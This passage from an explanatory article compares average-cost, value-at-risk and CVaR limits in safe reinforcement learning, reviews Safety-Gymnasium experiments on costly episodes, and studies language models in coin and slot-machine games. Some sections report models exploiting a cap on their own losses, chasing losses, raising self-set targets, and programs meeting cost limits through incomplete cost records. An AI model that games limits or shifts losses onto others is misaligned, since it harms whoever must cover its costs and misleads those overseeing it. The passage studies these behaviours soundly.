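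A common way to find the right mix is to have the program maximise E[R] − λE[C], where λ is a penalty per unit of cost. In this example the right penalty is 0.2, which makes both policies worth 10. The penalty is also the rate at which average reward rises with the limit, so raising the limit by 5 would add 1 to the average reward. The program would always choose the reckless policy if the penalty were lower and the safe one if it were higher. Learning algorithms typically raise the penalty when the average cost is over the limit and lower it when the average is under, so they may swing between the two policies instead of settling on the mix.

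Since every unit of cost has the same price, a program following the best policy has no reason to change its behaviour as costs accumulate. At a price of 0.2, an action that adds 4 to the reward and 10 to the expected cost is worth taking whether the program has already incurred a cost of 0, 24 or 200. A limit on average cost therefore allows very costly episodes but doesn't make the program more willing to gamble near the limit.

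### Limits on breaches and on the worst tenth

A chance constraint limits how often the cost may exceed d:

P(C > d) ≤ ε

In finance, the same rule is a limit on value at risk, or VaR, which is the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with a probability of at most ε. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, note that keeping VaR at or below d is equivalent to the chance constraint. If ε is 10%, the constraint allows the program in the example to be reckless in 10% of episodes.

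VaR does not depend on how bad the worst outcomes are. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* gives the example of two portfolios, each worth €1,000. In one, the worst 5% of outcomes are all losses of €100. In the other, they range from a loss of €100 to an arbitrarily large loss. Both portfolios have a VaR of €100.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average cost of the worst share ε of outcomes. This can differ from the average of the costs above VaR. If the program is reckless in 2.5% of episodes, VaR at the 10% level is zero, and the episodes that cost more than zero average 100. But the worst tenth of episodes also includes some that cost nothing, so CVaR is only 25.

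Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a method that finds both measures at once. It uses the formula

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / ε

In the example, setting η to zero gives 0 + 2.5/0.1 = 25, and setting it to 25 gives 43.75. The minimum is at zero, which is the VaR. The formula is useful because it turns a tail measure into an ordinary average, which standard optimisation methods can handle. VaR is harder to optimise because it can jump. It goes from 0 to 100 as the reckless share passes 10%, while CVaR rises steadily and has reached 100 by that point.

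The table shows how often the program may be reckless under each limit, for three possible costs of a reckless episode.

| Cost of a reckless episode | Average cost at most 25 | Chance of exceeding 25 at most 10% | Average of worst tenth at most 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62.5% | 10% | 6.25% |
| 100 | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 10% | 0.25% |

The chance constraint allows the same share of reckless episodes however much each one costs. If each costs 40, the constraint is much stricter than the average-cost limit, but if each costs 1,000, it is looser, since it lets the average cost reach 100.

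*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) shows that a limit on average cost only loosely constrains the tail. If costs can't be negative, the limit guarantees only that the worst tenth of episodes average no more than ten times the limit, or 250 here. The program reaches 250 when it is reckless 2.5% of the time, at a cost of 1,000 each time.

The choice of measure also affects how the program learns. In Tetteh and Fleming's example of 100 episodes, the average cost is only 10, so an algorithm that uses the average would lower the penalty on cost. The worst tenth of episodes average 100, so an algorithm that uses CVaR, as Keswani and colleagues' does, would raise the penalty.

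### One choice near the limit

All three limits restrict the average of some penalty. For average cost, the penalty is a straight line, because each unit of cost counts the same. For breach probability, it is a step, 0 up to the limit and 1 beyond it. For CVaR, the formula uses a hinge, which is zero up to η and then rises in a straight line. If a program's costs stop counting at the cap, its penalty rises in a straight line to the cap and then stays flat.

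Suppose the program has spent 20 of its budget of 25. It can accept a certain further cost of 6 or gamble on an even chance of 0 or 40, and both options bring the same reward. Its total cost will be 26 if it takes the certain option, and either 20 or 60 if it gambles.

| Penalty on total cost C | Sure cost of 6 | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: C | 26 | 40 | Sure cost |
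| Step: 1 if C is over 25, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Gamble |
| Hinge at 25: max(C − 25, 0) | 1 | 17.5 | Sure cost |
| Flat top: min(C, 25) | 25 | 22.5 | Gamble |

Choosing the gamble is risk-seeking in the strict sense, because its average further cost is 20, compared with 6 for the alternative. With the step or the flat top, the program would still choose the gamble if the possible cost were 4,000 instead of 40.

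The step penalty and the flat top lead to different choices when the program can stay within the limit. If the sure cost were 4, the total would be 24, and a program with the step penalty would play safe, like the bird that needs only three seeds. A program with the flat top would still gamble, because the gamble's 22.5 is less than 24. A bank's owners can likewise gain from variance even while the bank is solvent.

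Once the program is over the limit, neither penalty gives it a reason to avoid further costs. Something similar can happen in the version of Sauté RL that Tetteh and Fleming tested, which replaces the reward with a penalty on every step after the program exceeds its cap. If the penalty is always the same size, further costs don't increase it. The program still has a reason to delay the breach, because an earlier breach means more penalized steps.

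A hinge penalty makes the program most cautious near the limit. Suppose it must choose between a sure cost of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. If it has spent nothing, neither option can take it past the limit of 25, so it is indifferent. If it has spent 20, the sure cost brings it to exactly 25 with no penalty, while the gamble has an average penalty of 2.5. If it has spent 40, both options have an average penalty of 20, so it is indifferent again.

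CVaR's hinge is at VaR, which may be lower than 25, but the sure cost of 6 would still be better. A hinge is convex wherever it is placed, so by Jensen's inequality a gamble with a higher average cost than a sure alternative can't have a lower average penalty. A limit on CVaR therefore doesn't make the program risk-seeking about cost, though it may still accept a costly gamble for a large enough reward.

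### Larger losses under a value-at-risk limit

A VaR limit can also distort the choices of someone who dislikes risk. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies a risk-averse investor who must keep the probability of ending below a certain level of wealth within a set limit. The investor can buy protection against any market outcome, but protection against the worst outcomes costs the most.

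A small version of the model has three outcomes: a normal market (90% probability), a slump (5%) and a crash (5%). The investor has $100 to spend on claims, each of which pays $1 if a particular outcome occurs. A claim on the normal market costs 83.75 cents, a claim on the slump 6.25 cents and a claim on the crash 10 cents. An investor with logarithmic utility, a common model of risk aversion, would spend $90 on claims on the normal market and $5 on claims on each of the other two outcomes.

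| Wealth in | No limit | At most a 5% chance of ending below $90 | Limit on the size of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal market | $107.5 | $106.8 | $104.3 |
| Slump | $80 | $90 | $90 |
| Crash | $50 | $49.7 | $70 |

With no limit, the investor has a 10% chance of ending below $90. To cut this to 5%, they must raise their wealth to $90 in either the slump or the crash. The slump takes an extra 63 cents' worth of claims and the crash takes $4, so they choose the slump. Part of the 63 cents comes from buying fewer crash claims, which leaves them slightly worse off in a crash than with no limit.

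Basak and Shapiro prove that this happens in general. The investor insures fully against moderately bad outcomes and leaves the worst ones uninsured, up to exactly the probability the limit allows. They propose limiting the value of the shortfalls instead. In the table's last column, claims that would cover every remaining shortfall below $90 may cost no more than $2, so the investor must also protect against the crash.

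In many of Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, losses in the worst outcomes were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under their alternative, but only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. So the VaR limit did much more harm by failing to prevent large losses than by adding to them.

The VaR limit also leads the investor to hold more shares than they would without it when their wealth is near the boundary between the insured and uninsured outcomes, because they hope to get back to the required level. If the market falls much further, they give up on reaching that level and return to their usual holdings. The extra shares expose them to more risk than their own taste would lead them to take, but holding them is not risk-seeking in the strict sense, because shares have a higher average return than bonds in this model. Under the alternative limit, the investor never holds a larger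 proportion of their wealth in shares than they would with no limit.

*Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* argues that such results come from models that are static or inconsistent over time, and finds that the concerns they raise do not apply in a consistent model. The reckless program illustrates this inconsistency. At the start of each episode, it has a 10% chance of drawing the reckless policy, which satisfies the chance constraint. Once it has drawn that policy, its chance of a breach is 100%, so it would have to abandon its plan if the constraint applied again at that point.

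Basak and Shapiro report that many of their results also hold when the VaR limit applies repeatedly, but they do not give the details. Much may depend on how often the limit applies and what the investor can do in between.

*The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) examines a limit that applies at every moment to a trader who cares little about extreme losses. A risk manager continually estimates how much the trader could lose over a short period if their position stayed the same. A strict enough limit on this estimate restrains the trader by capping the size of the position. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the limit stops working if the trader can buy and sell derivatives, because they can keep replacing one risky option with another that also meets the limit.

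### What a limit on the worst tenth leaves out

CVaR accounts for the size of bad outcomes, but not for how unevenly the cost is spread among them. If ten episodes in a hundred cost 25 each and the others cost nothing, the worst tenth average 25. The average is the same if one episode costs 250 and the other 99 cost nothing. A designer who thinks the single large cost is worse needs a penalty that gets steeper as the cost rises.

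Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, find that in many standard market models, a CVaR limit does not reduce the expected utility that some traders can reach. This applies to traders whose pain from a loss grows more slowly than the loss itself, either because they have limited liability or because they have the kind of value function that prospect theory describes.

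Suppose the trader's pain is the square root of the loss. Each of these gambles has the same average loss and adds the same amount to CVaR at the 10% level:

| Possible loss | Probability | Adds to CVaR | Trader's average pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001 |

A trader who sells insurance against rarer and larger disasters can therefore stay within the limit while suffering less and less. Armstrong and Brigo assume in their proof that the price of this insurance, relative to its probability of paying out, grows without bound for the worst outcomes, which lets the trader collect large fees. Real buyers might doubt that the trader could ever pay, which would restrict the strategy. Armstrong and Brigo also show that a limit does restrain the trader in reasonable markets if it uses a penalty that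 steepens, even modestly, as losses grow.

A limit on CVaR also fails if the program's record leaves out some of its costs. If the record caps each episode's cost at 25, the recorded average of the worst tenth cannot exceed 25, so the program meets the limit even if it is reckless in every episode. If the cap is 50, a reckless episode appears to cost 50, and the program can be reckless in 5% of episodes instead of 2.5% and still meet the limit.

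The program also needs a running total, because with a hinge the next unit of cost matters only if the total is past the hinge. An estimate of future costs is not enough. For example, a program may have spent 20 and face another 20 on average in the worst tenth of its possible futures. If it ignores what it has already spent, it will seem to be within a limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming warn that a program's estimate of its future costs from a given state is not interchangeable with the tail of whole-episode costs.

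CVaR can also be hard to estimate. The worst tenth of 100 episodes is only ten episodes, so one unusual result can change their average a lot. Keswani and colleagues prove that an error in the program's estimated cost distribution can grow by a factor of up to 1/√ε in its CVaR estimate, where ε is the fraction of outcomes in the tail. That factor is about 3 for the worst tenth and 10 for the worst hundredth.

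VaR estimates are usually steadier than CVaR estimates at the same level, because they ignore the size of the worst costs. Sarykalin and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the two measures at the same level describe different parts of the distribution. In one credit-risk example, the average of the worst 5% of losses equalled the VaR at the 1% level. They also suggest that a trader may prefer a VaR limit because someone else pays for the largest losses. A company's owner, who has to cover those losses, will probably prefer CVaR.

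Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating the tail directly. They use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean μ and variance σ²:

P(C ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

It guarantees that the chance of a breach is at most 10% if the limit is at least three standard deviations above the average cost. The program can estimate both quantities from all its episodes, not just the worst ones. (The ratio is the same as in the foraging model's z-score, but the guarantee does not require a bell curve.)

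With Cantelli's inequality, the program has to be much more cautious than a 10% limit on the chance of a breach requires. If the cost limit is 25 and a reckless episode costs 100, the program can be reckless in only 0.66% of episodes, compared with 2.5% under the CVaR limit and 10% under the chance constraint itself.

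## What safe reinforcement learning experiments show about the costliest episodes

A limit on average cost permits a few very costly episodes, but programs trained under such a limit might not produce any. Tetteh and Fleming measured the costliest episodes using simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of test tasks.

In the navigation tasks, a robot earns reward for reaching targets, pressing buttons or pushing a box. Each step in a hazard, or with another safety violation, adds one to its cost. In the locomotion tasks, a robot earns reward for running, and each step above a speed limit adds one to its cost. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps and the cost cap is 25, so a robot reaches the cap in a full-length episode if it breaks a rule on 2.5% of its steps.

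The first experiment used five common algorithms that limit average cost. Three are Lagrangian methods, which add an adjustable cost penalty to an ordinary learning algorithm (SAC, TRPO or PPO). The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the limit into each update of the policy. Each trained agent ran 100 new episodes, and Tetteh and Fleming averaged the costs of the ten costliest.

| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Worst tenth |
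|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

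The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the cap of 25. But the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describes only one of the nine rows. In the other eight, the average cost also exceeded the cap, so the algorithms had failed to enforce it. Those rows provide little evidence about what happens when a program obeys a limit on average cost.

The exception is CPO on PointGoal1, where the cost averaged 19 across all episodes and 139 in the worst tenth. That tenth produced almost three quarters of the total cost, while the other episodes averaged less than six each.

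A later experiment on PointPush1, the box-pushing task, produced two more cases of programs that were safe on average but not in the tail. SAC-Lagrangian's cost averaged 8 across all episodes and 76 across the worst tenth, while OQ-SAC's averaged 20 and 204. The worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean, so nearly all of OQ-SAC's cost came from those episodes. (Tetteh and Fleming give the ratio as 10.2, presumably because they rounded the mean.) The robot earned very little reward in all three cases, so the clearest examples of this pattern come from programs that barely did their task.

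### Stricter limits in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs:

- In 13 runs, the program learned to predict whether it could still avoid a violation. It pursued reward where it expected to succeed and concentrated on safety elsewhere.
- In four runs, the program could see what fraction of its allowance was left. Once it had gone over 25, a penalty replaced the reward on every step.
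- In 12 runs, the penalty on cost depended on the spread or the worst tenth of the last ten training episodes. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so this is a very noisy signal.
- In nine runs, the program predicted a range of possible future costs for each action, and the penalty depended on the upper end of that range.

None of the approaches worked. On PointGoal1, reward fell toward zero as the penalty on cost grew, but the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the versions of the last two approaches earned almost no reward at any setting, and the cost of their worst tenth of episodes was between 200 and 420.

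Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that any penalty on cost also discourages the task. This would explain the lost reward, but a robot that has given up on its task might be expected to stay safe. It may instead stop or circle inside a hazard, where every step adds to the cost. Consistent with this, plots of how costs built up under OQ-SAC show that the costliest navigation episodes accumulated violations over much of their length.

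The approach most relevant to behaviour near a limit, from *Sauté RL*, shows the program its remaining allowance. In its ideal form, the penalty for going over the limit is infinite, so no reward could justify a breach. Learning algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so they use a large finite one. *Sauté RL* proves that the value of the best policy approaches the ideal as the penalty grows.

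A finite penalty on each step after a breach adds up to little when the breach comes late in an episode. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it goes over the limit and loses 1 per step afterward. A breach with 900 steps left lowers its total reward by 1,800, but one with five steps left lowers it by only 10. A robot that could track how many steps were left would have a reason to take more risks toward the end. The theory in *Sauté RL* avoids this problem by assuming that episodes never end.

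Four runs on one task are too few to judge the approach, and *Sauté RL* reports better results than competing methods when staying within the limit matters most. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), a later paper on the same idea, found that changing the starting budget during training can reduce violations. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), McMahan and Zhu also used a running total of cost to handle limits that must hold at every step, and proved results on how hard that problem is to solve.

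### Locomotion

The results were much better in locomotion. The table gives each method's reward, followed by the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes. WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic), which Qisong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits the cost of the worst episodes instead of the average cost of all episodes.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
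| HalfCheetah | 2,868; 0 | 3,255; 597 | 3,146; 581 | 2,756; 0 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9 | 2,909; 6.1 | 171; 15 | −683; 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; 6.8 | 551; 54 | 481; 34.3 |
| Hopper | 877; 1.0 | 1,164; 97 | 517; 18 | 1,016; 179.8 |

OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming built from an earlier method, predicts the upper range of future costs and, during training, favours actions that might turn out better than expected. The costliest tenth of its episodes stayed within the cost cap in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. In the fifth Walker2d run, the figure for that tenth was 28.3, which exceeded the cap.

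However, a version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost instead of tail cost was also safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks on which Tetteh and Fleming tried it. The focus on the tail therefore wasn't essential for safety on those tasks. On Hopper, the average-cost version also earned more reward than the full method.

A stricter limit on average cost could also be enough. When SAC-Lagrangian was trained with a limit of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, its worst tenth of episodes averaged zero cost on both. Guaranteeing that the worst tenth averages no more than 25 requires an overall average of at most 2.5, and these programs' averages were below that. However, the reward on HalfCheetah was only 1,693, and each result comes from a single training run.

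### Why the tail was controllable in some tasks

Tetteh and Fleming argue that a program can control its costliest episodes if it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within the cap in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% of them on Walker2d, and it earned high rewards on both. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and highly rewarding.

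Part of this explanation is true by definition. If the worst ten episodes in a hundred average 25 or less, at least one of them must be within the cap, and so must the other ninety. Every program with a safe tail has at least 91 safe episodes in a hundred. The definition doesn't explain why some tasks allow a safe tail and others don't. One likely reason is that a running robot largely controls its own speed, whereas a navigating robot faces a new arrangement of hazards in every episode.

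To explore this, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run for each number:

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within the cap | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The costliest episodes generally had higher costs in runs with more hazards, although the run with two hazards was an exception. None of the five runs was safe. The run with one hazard does not fit the explanation neatly, because 90% of its episodes were safe, with an average reward of 28, yet the cost of its costliest episodes was still too high. Each setting was run only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

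Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that all the tasks with a controllable tail were locomotion tasks and all those without one were navigation tasks. Any other difference between the two groups could therefore explain the result. Most of the main results are also based on three training runs.

The amount or details of training may also matter. Keswani and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 too, and their version had an average cost of 20 and a reward of 15, compared with 48 and 25 in Tetteh and Fleming's experiment. Their version of WCSAC had an average cost of only 3.2, so its worst tenth of episodes can't have averaged more than 32. That upper limit is slightly over the cap, but far below 130, which Tetteh and Fleming's stricter methods never got under. Its reward was 5.5, about a fifth of what the best programs in Tetteh and Fleming's experiment earned. It therefore seems possible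 to keep the average cost of the worst episodes close to the cap on this task, though with much less reward.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, trained a program that depends on finding safe, rewarding episodes. It sorts its own past episodes into good ones, which stayed within the cost limit and earned a high reward, and bad ones, then learns to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad. They report that it kept average cost within a limit of 18 on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. These included button-pressing tasks like those in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, where every program's average cost was above 25.

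Hoang and colleagues' program started from a policy that had trained for up to 30 million steps, whereas Tetteh and Fleming's had at most one million steps of training. Some of the failures in navigation may therefore be due to too little training. But Hoang and colleagues warn that their method won't work if safe episodes are too hard to generate, which fits Tetteh and Fleming's explanation.

### Methods that limit the tail directly

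Several methods limit the costliest episodes, but researchers have tested them in such different ways that the results are hard to compare. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) presents a method that limits conditional value at risk (CVaR) while keeping each change to the policy small. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) presents the method that OQ-SAC adapts.

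| Work | What the program must limit | Safety results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Oh | Average of the worst eighth | Number of violations, and reward relative to violations |
| McCarthy and colleagues | Average of the worst episodes | Average of the worst half and the worst quarter |
| Keswani and colleagues | Average of the worst half | Average cost |
| Tangri and Calliess | Chance of exceeding the limit | How often programs exceeded it |

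WCSAC had mixed results when other researchers tested it. In Tetteh and Fleming's locomotion tests, the costliest tenth of its episodes was safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its reward on Ant was large and negative. The comparison with OQ-SAC may be unfair to WCSAC, because they used the same cost penalty for WCSAC on all four tasks but chose OQ-SAC's penalty separately for each task.

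Their version of WCSAC also assumed that future costs follow a bell curve, which would put the average of the worst tenth about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If ninety episodes have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30. The formula then estimates the average of the worst tenth at about 63, but the actual average is 100.

Tangri and Calliess measured how much a bell curve can underestimate the chance of rare events. In a task where a robot had to run on a limited battery, the limit was typically about six standard deviations above the average cost. If costs followed a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the limit would be around one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

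A limit on costs in the worst episodes can also make a program too cautious to learn its task. Kim and Oh found that WCSAC robots stayed at their starting positions in one simulation, which they blamed on unstable adjustment of the penalty during training. McCarthy and colleagues saw something similar in a maze with two routes to the goal. The short route usually had a low cost but occasionally a very high one, while the long route had a fixed cost within the limit. When the high cost on the short route was rare enough, WCSAC took neither route.

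McCarthy and colleagues think that the program overestimated the cost of the long route, which made it explore too cautiously. Their method, which is designed to try actions whose costs are uncertain, found the long route. The frozen robots were cautious because of what they had learned in training, so their caution isn't evidence that they became careful as their allowance ran down.

Kim and Oh provide the clearest evidence that the choice of limit matters, because they ran the same algorithm with a limit on the worst eighth of episodes and with a limit on the average. Limiting the worst eighth led to fewer violations in three of five tasks and about the same number in the other two. They also tested their method on a real wheeled robot, which had no collisions or near misses in ten episodes. Ten episodes are too few to establish safety, since a robot that fails in a quarter of episodes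 would still complete ten without a failure about one time in eighteen.

Keswani and colleagues report average costs below 25 for their method on all ten of their main tasks. On three of these, the average was 2.4 or less, so the costliest tenth of episodes must also have averaged less than the cap of 25. On PointGoal1, the average was 16.9, so the costliest tenth could have averaged as much as 169.

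Tangri and Calliess trained their program to keep the chance of exceeding the limit below 2%, with 30 training runs on each of three tasks. It met the target in every run on the battery task and in 87% of runs on the other two. The constraint again greatly reduced reward in navigation. On their version of PointGoal, the program earned a reward of 4, compared with 69 for a program with no limit, even though the cost limit was 100 instead of 25. A competing method that limits CVaR met the target equally often on that task and earned slightly more. Tangri and Calliess report how often programs exceeded the limit, but not by how much.

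Two methods can also look equally safe because the comparison barely measures the costliest episodes. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared WCSAC with a program that tracks its own costs and found similar costs in most tasks. But in this comparison, WCSAC limited the average cost of the worst 90% of episodes, which is almost the same as limiting the average over all episodes.

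### Testing for gambling as the budget runs down

Most of the programs in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments could not see how much of their allowance they had used; only four runs displayed the remaining amount. The other programs' heavy tails are therefore unlikely to be a response to a shrinking budget, although a program might pick up indirect clues, such as its position.

Difficult layouts are a more likely cause. Tetteh and Fleming turned off the programs' random choice of actions during testing and generated a new layout for each episode, so most of the variation in cost presumably came from the layouts. They also used the same 100 random seeds to test every program on a task. If the same layouts were the costliest for many programs, that would support this explanation.

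Plots of cost within an episode can't show whether a robot becomes risk-seeking near its budget limit. If costs rise faster after the robot has used up its budget, it may have become risk-seeking, or it may be stuck in a hazard. Sorting recorded episodes by remaining budget has the same weakness, because robots with little budget left are more often in difficult places.

A better test would put the robot in exactly the same position many times and change only the remaining budget it sees. Suppose it has to choose between two routes that earn the same reward, with no other costs ahead. The long route always costs 8. The short route costs nothing three times in four and 40 otherwise, an average of 10, so choosing it would be risk-seeking in the strict sense. The best choice depends on what the program has learned to minimise:

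| Budget left | Average cost | Chance of exceeding the cap | Average amount over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Long | Either | Either |
| 20 | Long | Long | Long |
| 5 | Long | Short | Long |
| None, cap already exceeded | Long | Either | Long |

Only a program that minimises the chance of a breach should gamble, and only when it has less than 8 left. A fixed penalty on every step after a breach creates a similar incentive, so the programs that Tetteh and Fleming trained with their allowance as an input would be good to test. Tetteh and Fleming report those programs' rewards and costs, but not how the programs' choices changed with the budget.

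The robot would need to have trained with many different starting budgets, or it might behave oddly with a low one simply because it had rarely seen one. *Sauté RL* describes how to do this by picking the starting budget at random. It also reports that a program trained with one budget can work with others, which suggests that the budget affects what the program does. But a robot could keep its total cost down by choosing steadier routes or by taking gambles that usually succeed, so total cost alone doesn't show whether it avoids risk or seeks it.

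The experimenter should then change the long route so that it uses 3 units of budget instead of 8. A robot that gambles only to avoid a breach should take the long route when it has 5 units left and switch to the short one only below 3. If it still takes the short route with 5 left, it has probably learned to act recklessly whenever its budget is low, whether or not gambling would help.

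## Language-model agents that can see their budget running out

Unlike most of the simulated robots, a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) can read its remaining budget in plain words. The budget may be money in a game or the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model can still produce. An experimenter can change the budget by editing one number in the model's instructions and leaving everything else the same.

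### Five models play the coin game

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried their coin game on five language models. Each model started with $1. The sure coin paid $1, and the risky coin could win or lose $10. The researchers told each model it was a rational player who wanted to maximise its expected returns, and asked which coin it would pick first.

| Models | Three rounds | Three rounds, told to answer fast | Ten rounds |
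|---|---|---|---|
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Risky | Sure | Sure |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Sure | – | Sure |

The three models in the top row are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they had time to think, they chose the best first move in both games.

At least two of the models seem to have taken the risk because they solved the problem, though a liking for gambling when poor could explain the others' choices. In the three-round game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both gave the correct values of the two possible first moves, about $6.88 for the risky coin and $6.50 for the sure one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a careful calculation but did not show one. It preferred the risky coin for its chance of a much larger bankroll.

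The instructions also left open whether a player with $1 who loses $10 still owes $9. Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed in the three-round game that a loss could not take it below zero, but in the ten-round game it counted the full $10. Counting the full loss reduced the value of gambling first from $9 to $4.50 in winnings. The sure coin was worth $10, which was better either way, so the model chose the right coin for the wrong reason. It would have chosen the sure coin in the three-round game too if it had counted the full loss there. The two answers differ because the model read the rules differently, so they do not show that having more rounds left made it careful.

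Jarne Ornia and colleagues interpret the hurried answers as implicit risk aversion, but a risk-neutral player who overlooked the cap on its losses would also take the sure coin.

They printed one answer from each model for each set of instructions, and they say they did not aim for statistically significant results. All five models date from 2025 or earlier. The test does show that some models of that period could find and use a cap on their own losses. This matters to anyone who has to cover an agent's debts, whether or not the agent has a taste for risk. Telling the player that it must repay any debt would help to separate use of the cap from a taste for risk. A model that solves the stated problem should then take the sure coin, while one drawn to long odds when poor should keep gambling.

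### Slot machines and self-set targets

A much larger set of experiments comes from Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* They tested six small or older models: Gemma-2-9B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ("Addiction" here describes a pattern of betting, and the researchers do not suggest that the models feel cravings.)

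In the main experiment, a model started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so the model lost 10% of each bet on average. It could stop at any time. Stopping had a higher average return than betting and no variance, so any bet was risk-seeking in the strict sense.

Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed bet of $10 and 1,600 in which it chose a bet between $5 and $100. With fixed bets, 0% to 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models chose their own bets, 5% to 72% did.

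Lee and colleagues also report that the models chased losses. The models that chose their own bets raised the share of their balance at stake by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. But these averages count every decrease as zero, so even a player who bets at random will seem to raise its bets. Suppose a player has $100 and picks $10 or $20 by coin toss each time. By this measure, it raises the share at stake by about 40% after a loss and 17% after a win. The models' figures are higher, but much of the apparent loss-chasing could come from this way of measuring it.

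A further test on LLaMA-3.1-8B gives better evidence that the response to losses matters. The researchers gave the model more freedom in stages:

| How the stake was set | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% |
| Chosen once, up to $70 | 5% |
| Chosen every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Chosen every round, up to the whole balance | 80% |

The large jump comes when the model can change its stake after seeing a result. The rules may explain part of the jump, because a player who loses $70 has $30 left and can't place the same bet again. The model also often declined to bet when the stake was fixed.

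When GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt, it was usually after many small bets rather than one desperate one, which is nearly the opposite of bold play. With a cap of $70, it bet only about $15 to $20 a round and kept going for 17 to 20 rounds. In a typical game, it would have staked roughly $300 and lost $30 on average.

The experiment most relevant to risk-seeking near a target offered a safe exit and three gambles that lost on average. The most and least variable gambles had the same average loss, so a choice between them depended on variance alone. In half the games, the researchers asked the model to set itself a profit goal.

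| | No goal | Self-set goal |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the most variable gamble | 26–32% | 38–42% |
| Games ending in bankruptcy | about 19% | about 36% |
| Games in which the model raised its target | 11–17% | 48–50% |

Giving the models a goal raised the share of highly variable bets in five of the six. A sensible gambler with a fixed target would also prefer such bets, because they can reach the target in fewer rounds and so lose less to the house. But that gambler should stop on reaching the target, and in about half the games with a goal, the model raised its target instead. Needing a fixed amount therefore explains the more variable bets better than it explains the raised targets.

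These figures compare different instructions, not different balances, so we cannot tell from them whether a model turned to the variable gamble as its money ran out. The researchers came closer to answering that question by examining the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B. They found a pattern that tracked the remaining balance, and when they removed it, the model bet more. Keeping track of its balance therefore seems to have restrained this model on average.

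Telling the models to maximise expected value narrowed the difference between fixed and freely chosen bets in every model that showed one. Some of the gambling may therefore reflect an unclear goal, since a prompt that presents a slot machine might reasonably be read as an instruction to play.

### Short stacks in poker

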